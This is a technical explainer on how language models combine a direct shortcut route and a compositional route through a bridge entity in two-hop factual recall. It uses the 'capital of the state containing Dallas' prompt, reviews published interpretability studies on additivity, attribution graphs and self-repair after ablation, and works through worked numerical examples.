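For **relation heads**, the inverse ratio is above ten. They raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind, such as countries, without raising the correct one more than the others.

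**Mixed heads** fall between these limits. In one mixed head, on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the relation's tokens contributed 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball", while the subject's tokens contributed 0.40 to "basketball". "Games" would have ranked first on the relation's contribution alone, but "basketball" ranked first in the head's total, at 1.43 against 1.35.

**MLPs** raise the scores of many possible answers to the relation, again without favouring the right one. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the tokens the MLPs together raised most included the beginnings of "Niger" and "Burkina Faso".

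Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the right answer's mean-centred logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that pushed against the answer, so these percentages are shares of a total that excludes the main opposing terms.

They also removed each mechanism in turn and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The last four columns give the percentage increase in loss.

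| Relation in the prompt | Loss in intact model | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 128 | 503 | 79 | 714 |
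| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 112 | 578 | 146 | 249 |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | 197 | 235 | 101 | 256 |

Every removal raised the loss, though by as little as 11 percent in one case. Removing relation heads or MLPs often raised it the most, even though neither raises the right answer above other answers of the same type. They matter because they raise countries above everything else the model associates with the Colosseum, including Rome. The logit difference between Italy and Spain would capture almost none of this contribution.

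To avoid self-repair, Chughtai and colleagues removed only each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. These contributions add by definition, apart from the final rescaling, so the experiment could not have detected one mechanism changing another's output.

### How independent the mechanisms are

Swapping outputs between prompts gives better evidence of independence. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads on a prompt about one athlete's sport and inserted them into a prompt about another's. Performance did not fall on average, so these heads were not carrying information about the athlete. The same swap on prompts about countries slightly reduced the logit difference between the two countries. Swapping all the MLP outputs at the last token also did not reduce average performance on the sports prompts. For some other relations, however, the MLPs' effect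 depended on the subject, which Chughtai and colleagues did not explain.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar structure in an 18-layer model using a different method. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports in general, and another ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing the start of either path had a large effect on the answer's logit but comparatively little effect on the start of the other path.

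Some of the one-hop mechanisms depend on each other. For example, one subject head in Pythia-2.8b attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city, so the relation partly controls how much the head contributes. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and considered them relatively unimportant.

Information about the subject also reaches the relation's tokens before the last token attends to them. In one mixed head, "Italy" ranked first in the contribution from the relation's tokens for the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from earlier relation tokens to the subject, Italy fell to 78th. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, a head that attends only to the relation wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Blocking attention from the relation to the subject removed this difference. Chughtai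 and colleagues concluded that larger models probably have more sophisticated circuits, so their results should be applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku with caution.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add contributions because combining several shallow circuits takes fewer steps than using one precise circuit. Small contributions to wrong answers have little effect on the output as long as the right answer's total logit is much higher, because the softmax turns a large lead in logits into a probability near 1.

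### From one hop to two

Component outputs still sum on two-hop prompts, because the architecture adds them, but the four mechanisms may not carry over. Chughtai and colleagues conjecture that additivity might explain how a model completes "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" in one forward pass, but they leave the question to future work.

Their subject and relation mechanisms also don't correspond to the direct and compositional routes. Both mechanisms contribute to recalling a single fact, so both could operate within the second hop of the compositional route. For example, the Texas representation could raise all Texan cities while the word "capital" raises all state capitals.

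| Source | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Austin gets the highest score, though no component has retrieved the capital of Texas. This would still be the compositional route, because the model represents Texas and uses it to reach the answer. If Dallas also raised the scores of Texan cities without involving the representation of Texas, the direct route would add another contribution, and the two routes would be additive in this sense. The one-hop results can't show whether real models work this way on two-hop prompts.

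### The Dallas graph

The most detailed published picture of both routes on one prompt is the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph is a map of which internal signals, called features, influenced which others on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features into groups by hand, and the graph connected them as follows:

- Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate Texas features.
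- In parallel, features for "capital" activate features that favour the names of capitals, which they labelled "say a capital".
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of Austin, both directly and through a group labelled "say Austin".
- A separate edge runs from Dallas straight to "say Austin".

The first three connections form the compositional route, and the last is the shortcut. Texas and "say a capital" converge on Austin in a way that resembles the addition in one-hop recall.

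Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude itself used the Texas features. They kept the Dallas prompt unchanged, set those features to −2 times their normal activation, and added features for another place. Without this intervention, the model gave Austin a probability of 98 percent.

| Features injected in place of Texas | Injection strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
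| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

In all five cases, the model gave the capital of the injected place. The three places that are not American states needed a stronger injection, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

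The swaps are poor evidence that the direct route contributes little, even though Austin lost with Dallas still in the prompt. Reversing the compositional route's signal can outweigh a substantial direct contribution. Suppose the compositional route adds 3 units to Austin's logit and the direct route adds 2, or 40 percent of the total. Setting the Texas contribution to zero would leave Austin with 2. Setting it to −2 times its normal value would turn +3 into −6, and the total would be −4.

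Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed feature groups without replacing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. So the model handles the state and the request for a capital fairly independently. But these results don't separate the two routes to Austin, because both start at Dallas and suppressing Dallas weakens both.

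### Why the edges add by construction

To build such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. They train it to keep few features active at once, so that it is easier to interpret. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

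The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference between its output and the real MLPs. They also freeze two parts of the computation at their values from the real run on that prompt:

- the attention patterns, which are the shares Aₖ that determine how much each head reads from each position
- the divisors in the rescaling steps throughout the model

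The result reproduces the real model's output exactly on that prompt. With these parts frozen, every path from one feature to the next is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the total weight of all linear paths between them, through the stream and through attention heads. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

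The edges into "say Austin" therefore add because the method defines them that way, which is no evidence that the routes add. Even in the substitute model, the routes can interact, because a feature activates only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas and 2 from Dallas. Its activation is 5 with both inputs and 0 with either alone, so INT for that feature is +5. The graph for the intact prompt would still show edges of 3 and 2, which look like a 60 to 40 split.

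Freezing attention hides another kind of interaction, in which one signal changes how much a head reads from another signal. This can happen because a head's attention score, before the softmax, is a sum of products, each pairing a feature at the position doing the reading with a feature at the position being read (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

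A hypothetical head at the end of the Dallas prompt would write 5 units towards Austin if it attended only to "Dallas". A Texas signal at the last position raises its attention to "Dallas" from 0.2 to 0.6, so the head writes 3 units instead of 1. The graph would credit all 3 units to Dallas, although 2 of them depend on Texas. The real graph would look the same whether its shortcut edge was inflated in this way or was entirely independent of Texas.

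The interventions don't resolve this either. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values when they perturb features, and Lindsey and colleagues adopted their technique. The Texas swaps therefore show the effect of changing the bridge while each attention head keeps attending to the same positions.

Frozen attention can hide the most important step in a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show why the model had read from that option instead of the others. Kamath and colleagues later traced the choice to heads that attend to features marking correct answers. Their method splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, so researchers could use it to look for a Texas signal that directs attention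 to Dallas. It explains these scores better than it explains the final attention patterns, because positions compete for attention in the softmax. It does not yet automatically identify which competing signals mattered.

The graph has other limits as evidence about shares. Error terms have no incoming edges, so if Dallas influences Austin through something the features fail to capture, the graph doesn't trace that influence back to Dallas. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the substitute and the real model, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those successes. The Dallas graph therefore can't establish how often both routes are active together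 or how they combine.

### What an additive account predicts

If the routes add, INT is zero in the four runs, apart from a small contribution from the final rescaling. Any three scores then determine the fourth:

Y₀₀ = Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₁₁

An experimenter can therefore predict the score with both routes off from the other three runs and compare it with the measured score.

The prediction also applies to partial changes. Halving the Texas signal should lower the logit difference by the same amount whether the direct route is on or off. A plot of the logit difference against the strength of the Texas signal would then show two curves, one with the direct route on and one with it off, separated by a constant gap. The curves need not be straight, because the compositional route's contribution could vary non-linearly with the Texas signal and still add to the direct route's.

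A zero INT could also arise by accident, if one interaction cancelled another. If the routes are strictly independent, turning off either one should also leave the other's heads reading from the same positions and writing the same amounts towards Austin. An experimenter can test this inside the model, but only if the attention patterns are free to change when a route is turned off.

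## When one route gates, replaces or competes with the other

In a two-hop query, an attention head, an MLP unit or a late suppressing component could make the two routes interact. Even when their logits add, the routes can appear to compete because rival answers share one softmax.

The table shows the scores the four runs would give in some invented cases. The score is the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento, except in the last row.

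| Mechanism | Both routes (Y₁₁) | Compositional only (Y₁₀) | Direct only (Y₀₁) | Neither (Y₀₀) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas draws a head's attention to "Dallas" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Texas draws a head's attention away from "Dallas" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| An MLP unit needs both signals | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| The direct route inhibits an MLP unit | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A late component suppresses strong predictions | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
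| The bridge is a rival answer (Austin minus Texas) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### What produces each pattern

A head's attention depends partly on its query, a vector that the model computes from the stream at the reading position. If Texas is already in the stream at the last token, it becomes part of the query and can change how much the head reads from "Dallas".

In the earlier example of such a head, the compositional route gates the direct one. Texas raises the head's attention to "Dallas" from 0.2 to 0.6, so the direct route writes 3 units instead of 1. If the compositional route writes 3 units of its own, knocking it out removes 5 units in total, because the direct route's output also falls by 2.

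Gating can also work in the other direction. If Texas lowers the head's attention to "Dallas" from 0.6 to zero, the direct route writes 3 units only when the compositional route is off. One route replaces the other, so knocking out either one alone does not reduce the total output.

An MLP unit with a threshold can need both signals to activate, like the "say Austin" feature in the earlier example. In the table, Texas contributes 3 to the unit's input, Dallas contributes 2, and the unit outputs only the amount above 3. With a threshold of zero, the same unit would output 5, 3, 2 and 0 in the four runs, which is additive. If the threshold is zero and the direct route contributes −2, that route has no effect alone but lowers the output by 2 when the compositional route is on.

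A late component can also suppress a token that the stream already promotes. This is called copy suppression in some attention heads and erasure in some MLPs. In the table, the routes write 3 and 2 units, and the late component removes half of any total above 2. The routes then look partly redundant, although each writes the same amount in every run. If the component always removed half of the total, the scores would be 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and INT would be zero. Suppression therefore causes an interaction only when it is non-linear.

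The compositional route might also raise the logit of the bridge, Texas. Suppose Austin, Texas and one other answer are the only candidates, and all start with a logit of 0. The compositional route adds 3 to Austin's logit and 4 to Texas's, while the direct route adds 2 to Austin's. The two routes' effects on the logit difference between Austin and either rival add exactly. But Austin's probability is 0.727 with both routes on and 0.787 with only the direct route on. Knocking out the compositional route therefore makes the right answer more likely, even though that route adds more to Austin's logit than the direct route does.

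Replacement, inhibition and suppression all give a negative INT in these examples, so telling them apart also requires looking at attention patterns and at what each component writes.

### Looking for the bridge in the stream

Researchers have more often asked which route a model takes on a prompt than how the two routes combine. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the residual stream on 18 two-step tasks. Some tasks need factual recall, such as going from a landmark to its country and then to that country's capital. Others involve arithmetic, translation or spelling.

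Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, then a new input. The prompts didn't name the relations, because Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't want to steer the model towards the compositional route. The Dallas prompt names both "capital" and "state", so the balance between routes may differ there.

At each layer, they used the logit lens to find the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer's first token, which is 1 if the token ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. They took the highest value across layers as a measure of compositional processing and treated a low value as a sign of direct processing.

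Their main analysis used Llama 3 3B and included only examples where the model got both single steps and the whole question right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples. On 82 percent of the examples, the measure was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and in four other models the figure was between 77 and 85 percent. The balance depended on the task:

- When the model had to give the Spanish word for an English word's antonym, nearly every example had a strong intermediate signal.
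- When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, almost none did.
- When it had to add 100 to a number and double the result, the examples were spread more evenly between low and high values.

The 82 percent may overstate how distinct the two groups are. A value of at least 0.1 but below 0.5 requires a rank from third to tenth. That range is narrow in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so few examples could fall in it even if the bridge signal varied smoothly in strength.

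Khandelwal and Pavlick also investigated why the tasks differ. For each task, they fitted a translation, a single vector that is added to an input's embedding to give the answer's output embedding. They used 100 examples to fit it and tested it on the rest. Tasks that fitted a translation well tended to have weak intermediate signals (r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and 0.66 on average over five models). How well a task fitted a general linear map, which can also rotate and stretch the embedding, predicted the signals less well (average r² of 0.53).

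Perhaps an intermediate step adds little when one vector addition almost gives the answer. But the evidence is a correlation across about a dozen tasks, and its strength depends on the detection method. When Khandelwal and Pavlick read the residual stream by inserting its state into another prompt, the r² for Llama 3 3B fell to 0.30.

They also tested whether the model used the intermediate answers they had detected. For example, they took an internal state from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. The original Spanish answer became less likely, and the Spanish word for the inserted antonym became more likely. The state therefore carried an antonym that the model could translate into either language. The effects were smaller on questions about a product's company, and transferring states from one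 arithmetic task to another gave no clear evidence of a usable intermediate number.

### Sorting prompts into shortcuts and reasoning

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, first sorted two-hop prompts by the model's behaviour and then compared what happened inside it. A correctly answered prompt went into the shortcut set if it met any of these conditions:

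- The model no longer gave the right answer when synonyms replaced some of the words, which suggests that it had memorised the wording.
- The model still gave the right answer when the prompt hid the subject.
- The model still gave the right answer when the prompt hid relation words.

The reasoning set contained prompts that met none of these conditions and for which the model knew both single facts and went through the bridge when asked to write out its reasoning. For LLaMA-2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 prompts went into the shortcut set, 328 went into the reasoning set, and more than half went into neither.

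Yang, Sun and colleagues then blocked the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, over windows of 7 layers in the 7B model and 10 in the 13B model. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by 40 to 50 percent at the peak, in both sets of prompts. Blocking attention to every position except the subject had a similar effect. But blocking attention to the words for just one of the two relations had minimal or negative effects.

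They attribute the weak relation effects partly to redundancy among attention heads. Redundancy would fit the results if knocking out the non-subject positions together causes a large loss while knocking out each relation alone causes a small one. But the non-subject positions also include words outside the two relations, so the large loss may have another source. Knocking out the subject doesn't separate the two routes either, because both begin there.

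To tell the two sets apart, Yang, Sun and colleagues examined the stream at the subject's last token. They took the 1,000 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest there and calculated how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about a given entity. This share is the entity's attribute rate. Their Attribute Rate Ratio compares the bridge with the answer:

ARR = log(attribute rate of the bridge / attribute rate of the answer)

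A positive ARR counts as reasoning, and a zero or negative ARR counts as a shortcut. In LLaMA-2 7B, the bridge's rate was 58 percent in the reasoning set and 5 percent in the shortcut set. The answer's rate was similar in both sets, at 38 and 35 percent respectively.

Across eight models, the ARR classified between 86 and 92 percent of each set correctly. However, the shortcut set is much larger, so a small error rate there produces many false labels. For LLaMA-2 7B, the ARR correctly labeled about 288 of the 328 reasoning prompts but also labeled about 182 of the 1,878 shortcut prompts as reasoning. As a result, only about 61 percent of the prompts it labeled as reasoning came from the reasoning set. Its accuracy on the unsorted prompts could also be lower, since the sorting kept the clearest cases.

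In another experiment, Yang, Sun and colleagues weakened bridge-related tokens in the subject's representation and slightly strengthened subject-related ones. The probability of the right answer fell, which suggests the model used the bridge. They reported this test for the reasoning set, so it doesn't show whether the bridge also contributed to answers in the shortcut set.

Sorting prompts into two classes assumes that the model uses one route per prompt. If it still answers "Austin" with "capital" and "state" hidden, the direct route may be enough by itself. That is evidence of a high Y₀₁, but the compositional route might also be enough, as in the redundant case where each route alone scores 4.5 out of 5. The test would put the prompt in the shortcut set even if both routes work. The low bridge rate in that set suggests that such cases are uncommon, but the logit lens can miss a bridge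 that the model represents in another form.

### When the bridge becomes the answer

A strong bridge signal can also lead to the wrong answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. They compared three candidates on 568 prompts about people:

| Candidate with the highest rank | Example | Share of prompts |
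|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Leopold, the mother's spouse | 52.3% |
| Bridge | Maria, Mozart's mother | 42.4% |
| Answer that skips the first relation | Constanze, Mozart's spouse | 5.3% |

Giving the bridge as the answer was also a typical error in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, where small models said "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

To find out why the model sometimes gives the bridge instead of the answer, Yu and colleagues estimated how much neurons at each layer and position contributed to its prediction. They expected the model to use the first relation less on prompts it failed, but the word "mother" influenced the prediction more when the model wrongly gave the bridge than when it answered correctly.

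Their explanation depends on word order. The model can't use later words when processing earlier ones, so its internal state at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". By the late layers, that state strongly favours "Maria", because she would be the answer if the prompt ended there. In the failed cases, the last token reads this state at around layer 28, which leaves the model only a few layers to use Maria to retrieve Leopold. The signal raises Leopold's score, but it raises Maria's more.

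The bridge therefore both helps to retrieve Leopold and competes with him, as in the invented case where the compositional route adds 3 to Austin's logit and 4 to Texas's. Comparing Leopold with Maria could make the compositional route look harmful, while comparing him with an unrelated name could make it look helpful.

The Dallas prompt has a different word order, with "capital" and "state" before "Dallas", so the model can already have encoded which relation to apply to the bridge when it first computes the bridge. The 42 percent error rate may not apply to that format.

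If two-hop recall fails because the bridge is resolved too late, giving earlier layers access to it should help. Yu and colleagues added back attention, which gives a lower layer access to what higher layers computed and reruns the model from there. On a two-hop dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9 to 34.6 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. In the Mozart example, back attention mainly brought late-layer information from "mother" to the sixth layer at the last token. These results support the late-bridge explanation, but some of the gain may come from extra training, because the added mechanism was fine-tuned and the original models were not.

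### Right answers without both facts

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) investigated the direct route by checking whether models recalled the two component facts when they answered correctly. The researchers used one-hop questions to identify each fact's knowledge neurons, the MLP units that contribute strongly to that fact. They then measured the neurons' average activity on two-hop questions and counted the fact as not recalled if it fell too far below the one-hop level.

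By this test, the models often answered correctly without recalling both facts. The study called all such cases shortcuts.

| Share of correct answers without both facts | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 44% | 39% | 28% |
| Written reasoning, with examples in the prompt | 9% | 11% | 2% |

In most of the shortcut cases, the model recalled the second fact but not the first. The question's wording might have been enough to trigger "Texas has the capital Austin" without a step from Dallas to Texas. However, some neurons that contribute to this fact might just raise the score of "Austin", and the direct route could activate those too. The percentages also depend on the activity threshold, and a model could recall a fact with different neurons in a longer question, so they are rough estimates of how often a model uses the direct route.

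Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31 to 38 percent of wrong answers. In Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, amplifying random neurons corrected less than 3 percent. This suggests that weak recall causes some failures even when the model knows both facts. In LLaMA-2-7B, though, amplifying random neurons corrected 18 percent, so much of the improvement in that model may have had little to do with the facts.

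### Shortcuts that develop during training

Training may create a direct route from paths that originally needed several steps. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained small transformers from scratch to write out paths through artificial networks. Most of the networks had 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with more links within them than between them.

The models first learned to produce valid paths almost perfectly, then got worse with further training. Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85 in a network with 50 communities, and from 1.0 to 0.98 in one with 10. The most common error was jumping to a node three steps ahead, as though a direct link existed. The jumps often skipped nodes that connected different communities. Dai and colleagues call this path compression.

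A suggested explanation for why models skip nodes is that nodes several steps apart often occur in the same training sequence. The model learns these associations along with the real links, and jumps ahead when an association is stronger than the link to the next node. A similar pattern appeared when paths through a network of 500 people were turned into short stories. Models trained on the stories produced the most complete sequences early in training and skipped more people later.

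Skipping a node is an error when the task is to write out the path, but in a two-hop query a jump from Dallas to Austin still gives the right answer, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the skipped step. The model may also retain the longer route. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on a fifth of the paths raised accuracy by as much as 0.3, although this training could have retaught the model the missing steps.

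Yang, Sun and colleagues found a related change in LLaMA-2 7B when they fine-tuned it on text that mentioned subjects and answers together more often. In the reasoning set, the bridge's attribute rate fell from 58 to 27 percent, while the answer's rate hardly changed. Strengthening the direct association seems to have weakened the model's representation of the bridge. The result is evidence that training can replace one route with another, but it doesn't show that the direct route suppresses the compositional route during a single forward pass.

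### How a mixture of prompts can look additive

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of prompts using only the compositional route and 40 percent using only the direct route. Averaged over prompts, its scores on the four runs are the same as those of a model in which both routes contribute to every prompt.

| Prompts | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% use only the compositional route | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
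| 40% use only the direct route | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the mixture | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every prompt uses both routes additively | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixture, the compositional route supplies the whole answer for some prompts and contributes nothing to the others, though a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that it supplies 60 percent of each answer. Editing the fact that links Dallas to Texas would therefore have its full effect on some prompts and leave the others unchanged.

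The individual scores distinguish the two models, but INT does not, because it is zero for every prompt in both. In the mixture, knocking out the compositional route causes a loss of either 5 units or zero, while in the additive model the loss is always 3 units.

Averages can also hide strong interactions. Suppose the routes are redundant on half the prompts, with scores of 5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0, and both needed on the other half, with scores of 5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The averages are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The routes therefore look independent, each supplying half the answer, but INT is −4 on half the prompts and +4 on the rest.

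The knowledge-neuron experiments have the same problem. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* reports how much two-hop accuracy fell when the researchers switched off the neurons for each fact.

| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact off | 20.1 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Second fact off | 29.0 | 24.4 | 39.2 |
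| Sum of the two | 49.1 | 42.4 | 63.7 |
| Both facts off | 49.5 | 30.3 | 62.6 |

In Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the two separate losses add up almost exactly to the joint loss. If every answer required both facts and each intervention fully removed one, the sum would be twice the joint loss, because removing either fact would do as much damage as removing both.

Very different sets of prompts could produce the same failure counts. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts correctly, and switching off the first fact breaks 30, the second 50, and both together 80. The first fact might be necessary for 30 prompts and the second for a separate 50. Alternatively, 30 prompts might need both facts, 20 might need only the second, and another 30 might fail only when both are off. Only the second set contains prompts where either fact is enough. To tell the two sets apart, we would need to know which prompts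 failed under each intervention.

Routes can also be truly additive. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found two ways for the year to influence the answer. The year can change the model's representation of Ronaldo, or information about the year can pass directly to the last token.

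Niwa and colleagues found that the two contributions add and that the model uses both for most questions, in a balance that depends partly on the relation. A model can therefore use two routes on the same prompt, and assigning each prompt to one class would hide this. The result can't settle how the routes combine for Dallas, because the task is one-hop recall with an added condition and its direct route starts from the year instead of the subject.

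## How later components compensate for an ablation

Later components can make up for part of the loss from an ablation, which hides some of what the ablated component contributed. Researchers first studied this self-repair in one-hop recall, in ordinary text, and in a task where a model completes a sentence with a name. None of these early experiments used two-hop recall.

Suppose an attention head writes 3 units towards "Austin" at the end of the Dallas prompt. Ablating it changes the output in several steps:

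1. The head's output disappears from the residual stream, and its direct logit contribution disappears with it.
2. Later components read the altered stream. An attention head may compute a different query and read from other positions, and an MLP's neurons may become more or less active.
3. These components write different amounts towards "Austin".
4. The final rescaling uses a different divisor, because the length of the stream has changed.

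### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct logit contribution (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The head's own contribution falls from 0.5 to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model compensated for 60 percent of the loss.

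The result can also be negative. If ablating the same head lowered the logit by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head. But for a head that pushes against the right answer, a negative value indicates compensation. Removing a contribution of −0.5 might raise the logit by only 0.2 because other components push against the answer more.

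The formula works best for components that write directly to the answer's logit. Suppose an early component recalls Texas but contributes nothing directly to "Austin", and later heads use its output to add 3 units to the "Austin" logit. If the component is ablated and a backup restores enough of the Texas signal for 2 of those units, the logit falls by 1. ΔDE is zero, so the formula gives −1, which is classed as breakage even though the model recovered two thirds of the loss. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct contributions. That may exclude much of the compositional route.

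### Backup heads in a name-completion task

The first known case of self-repair came from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the repeated name's.

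Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect that "John" has appeared before.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry this information to the last token, where it steers other heads away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers in the circuit, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although it should have collapsed because the name movers write the answer.

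After the ablation, heads that had previously contributed little became the main contributors to the logit difference. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these and named them backup name mover heads. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers. The others varied more, and two attended equally to both names and copied both.

Ablating the name movers also changed the effect of two negative name mover heads. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they work against "Mary" in the intact model. After the ablation, they opposed "Mary" less, and one began to favour it. The small overall loss therefore reflects both new support for the answer and weaker opposition to it.

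Components other than the eight backup heads may also compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. For some sets of heads, their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original value. This suggests that the circuit lacked components that matter when others are removed.

### Copy suppression

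McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained why the negative heads relax. They concentrated on one of them, head 7 in layer 10, and described its behaviour in three steps. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", for example:

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the prompt.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

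This mechanism accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's output in ordinary web text.

In the name-completion task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the link by replacing what the negative heads received from the name movers with activations from sentences about other people. The negative heads then attended about equally to both names.

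A negative head of this kind is a counterweight. It opposes the name movers in the intact model and opposes them less when their signal weakens. A backup head compensates differently:

| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less |
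| Backup head | Attends little to "Mary" | Attends to "Mary" more and raises its logit |

McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair by dividing the change in its direct contribution by the sum of these changes across all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the repair, with backup heads and other components making up the rest.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the unembedding direction for "Mary" from the signal these heads received, most of them contributed about as much as before, so some other part of the name movers' output must control them.

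Copy suppression is unlikely to explain repair on the Dallas prompt. A copy suppression head attends to an earlier copy of the predicted word, and neither "Texas" nor "Austin" appears in the prompt. It could contribute if the prompt included worked examples that mentioned Austin.

### Ablating whole layers in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues traced the compensation in one-hop recall, the task closest to two-hop recall. They resample-ablated each layer of their 32-layer model in turn on 1,209 prompts, and recorded every layer's direct logit contribution before and after each ablation.

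In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect. In the intact model, late MLPs often lowered the logit of the most likely answer, an effect known as MLP erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

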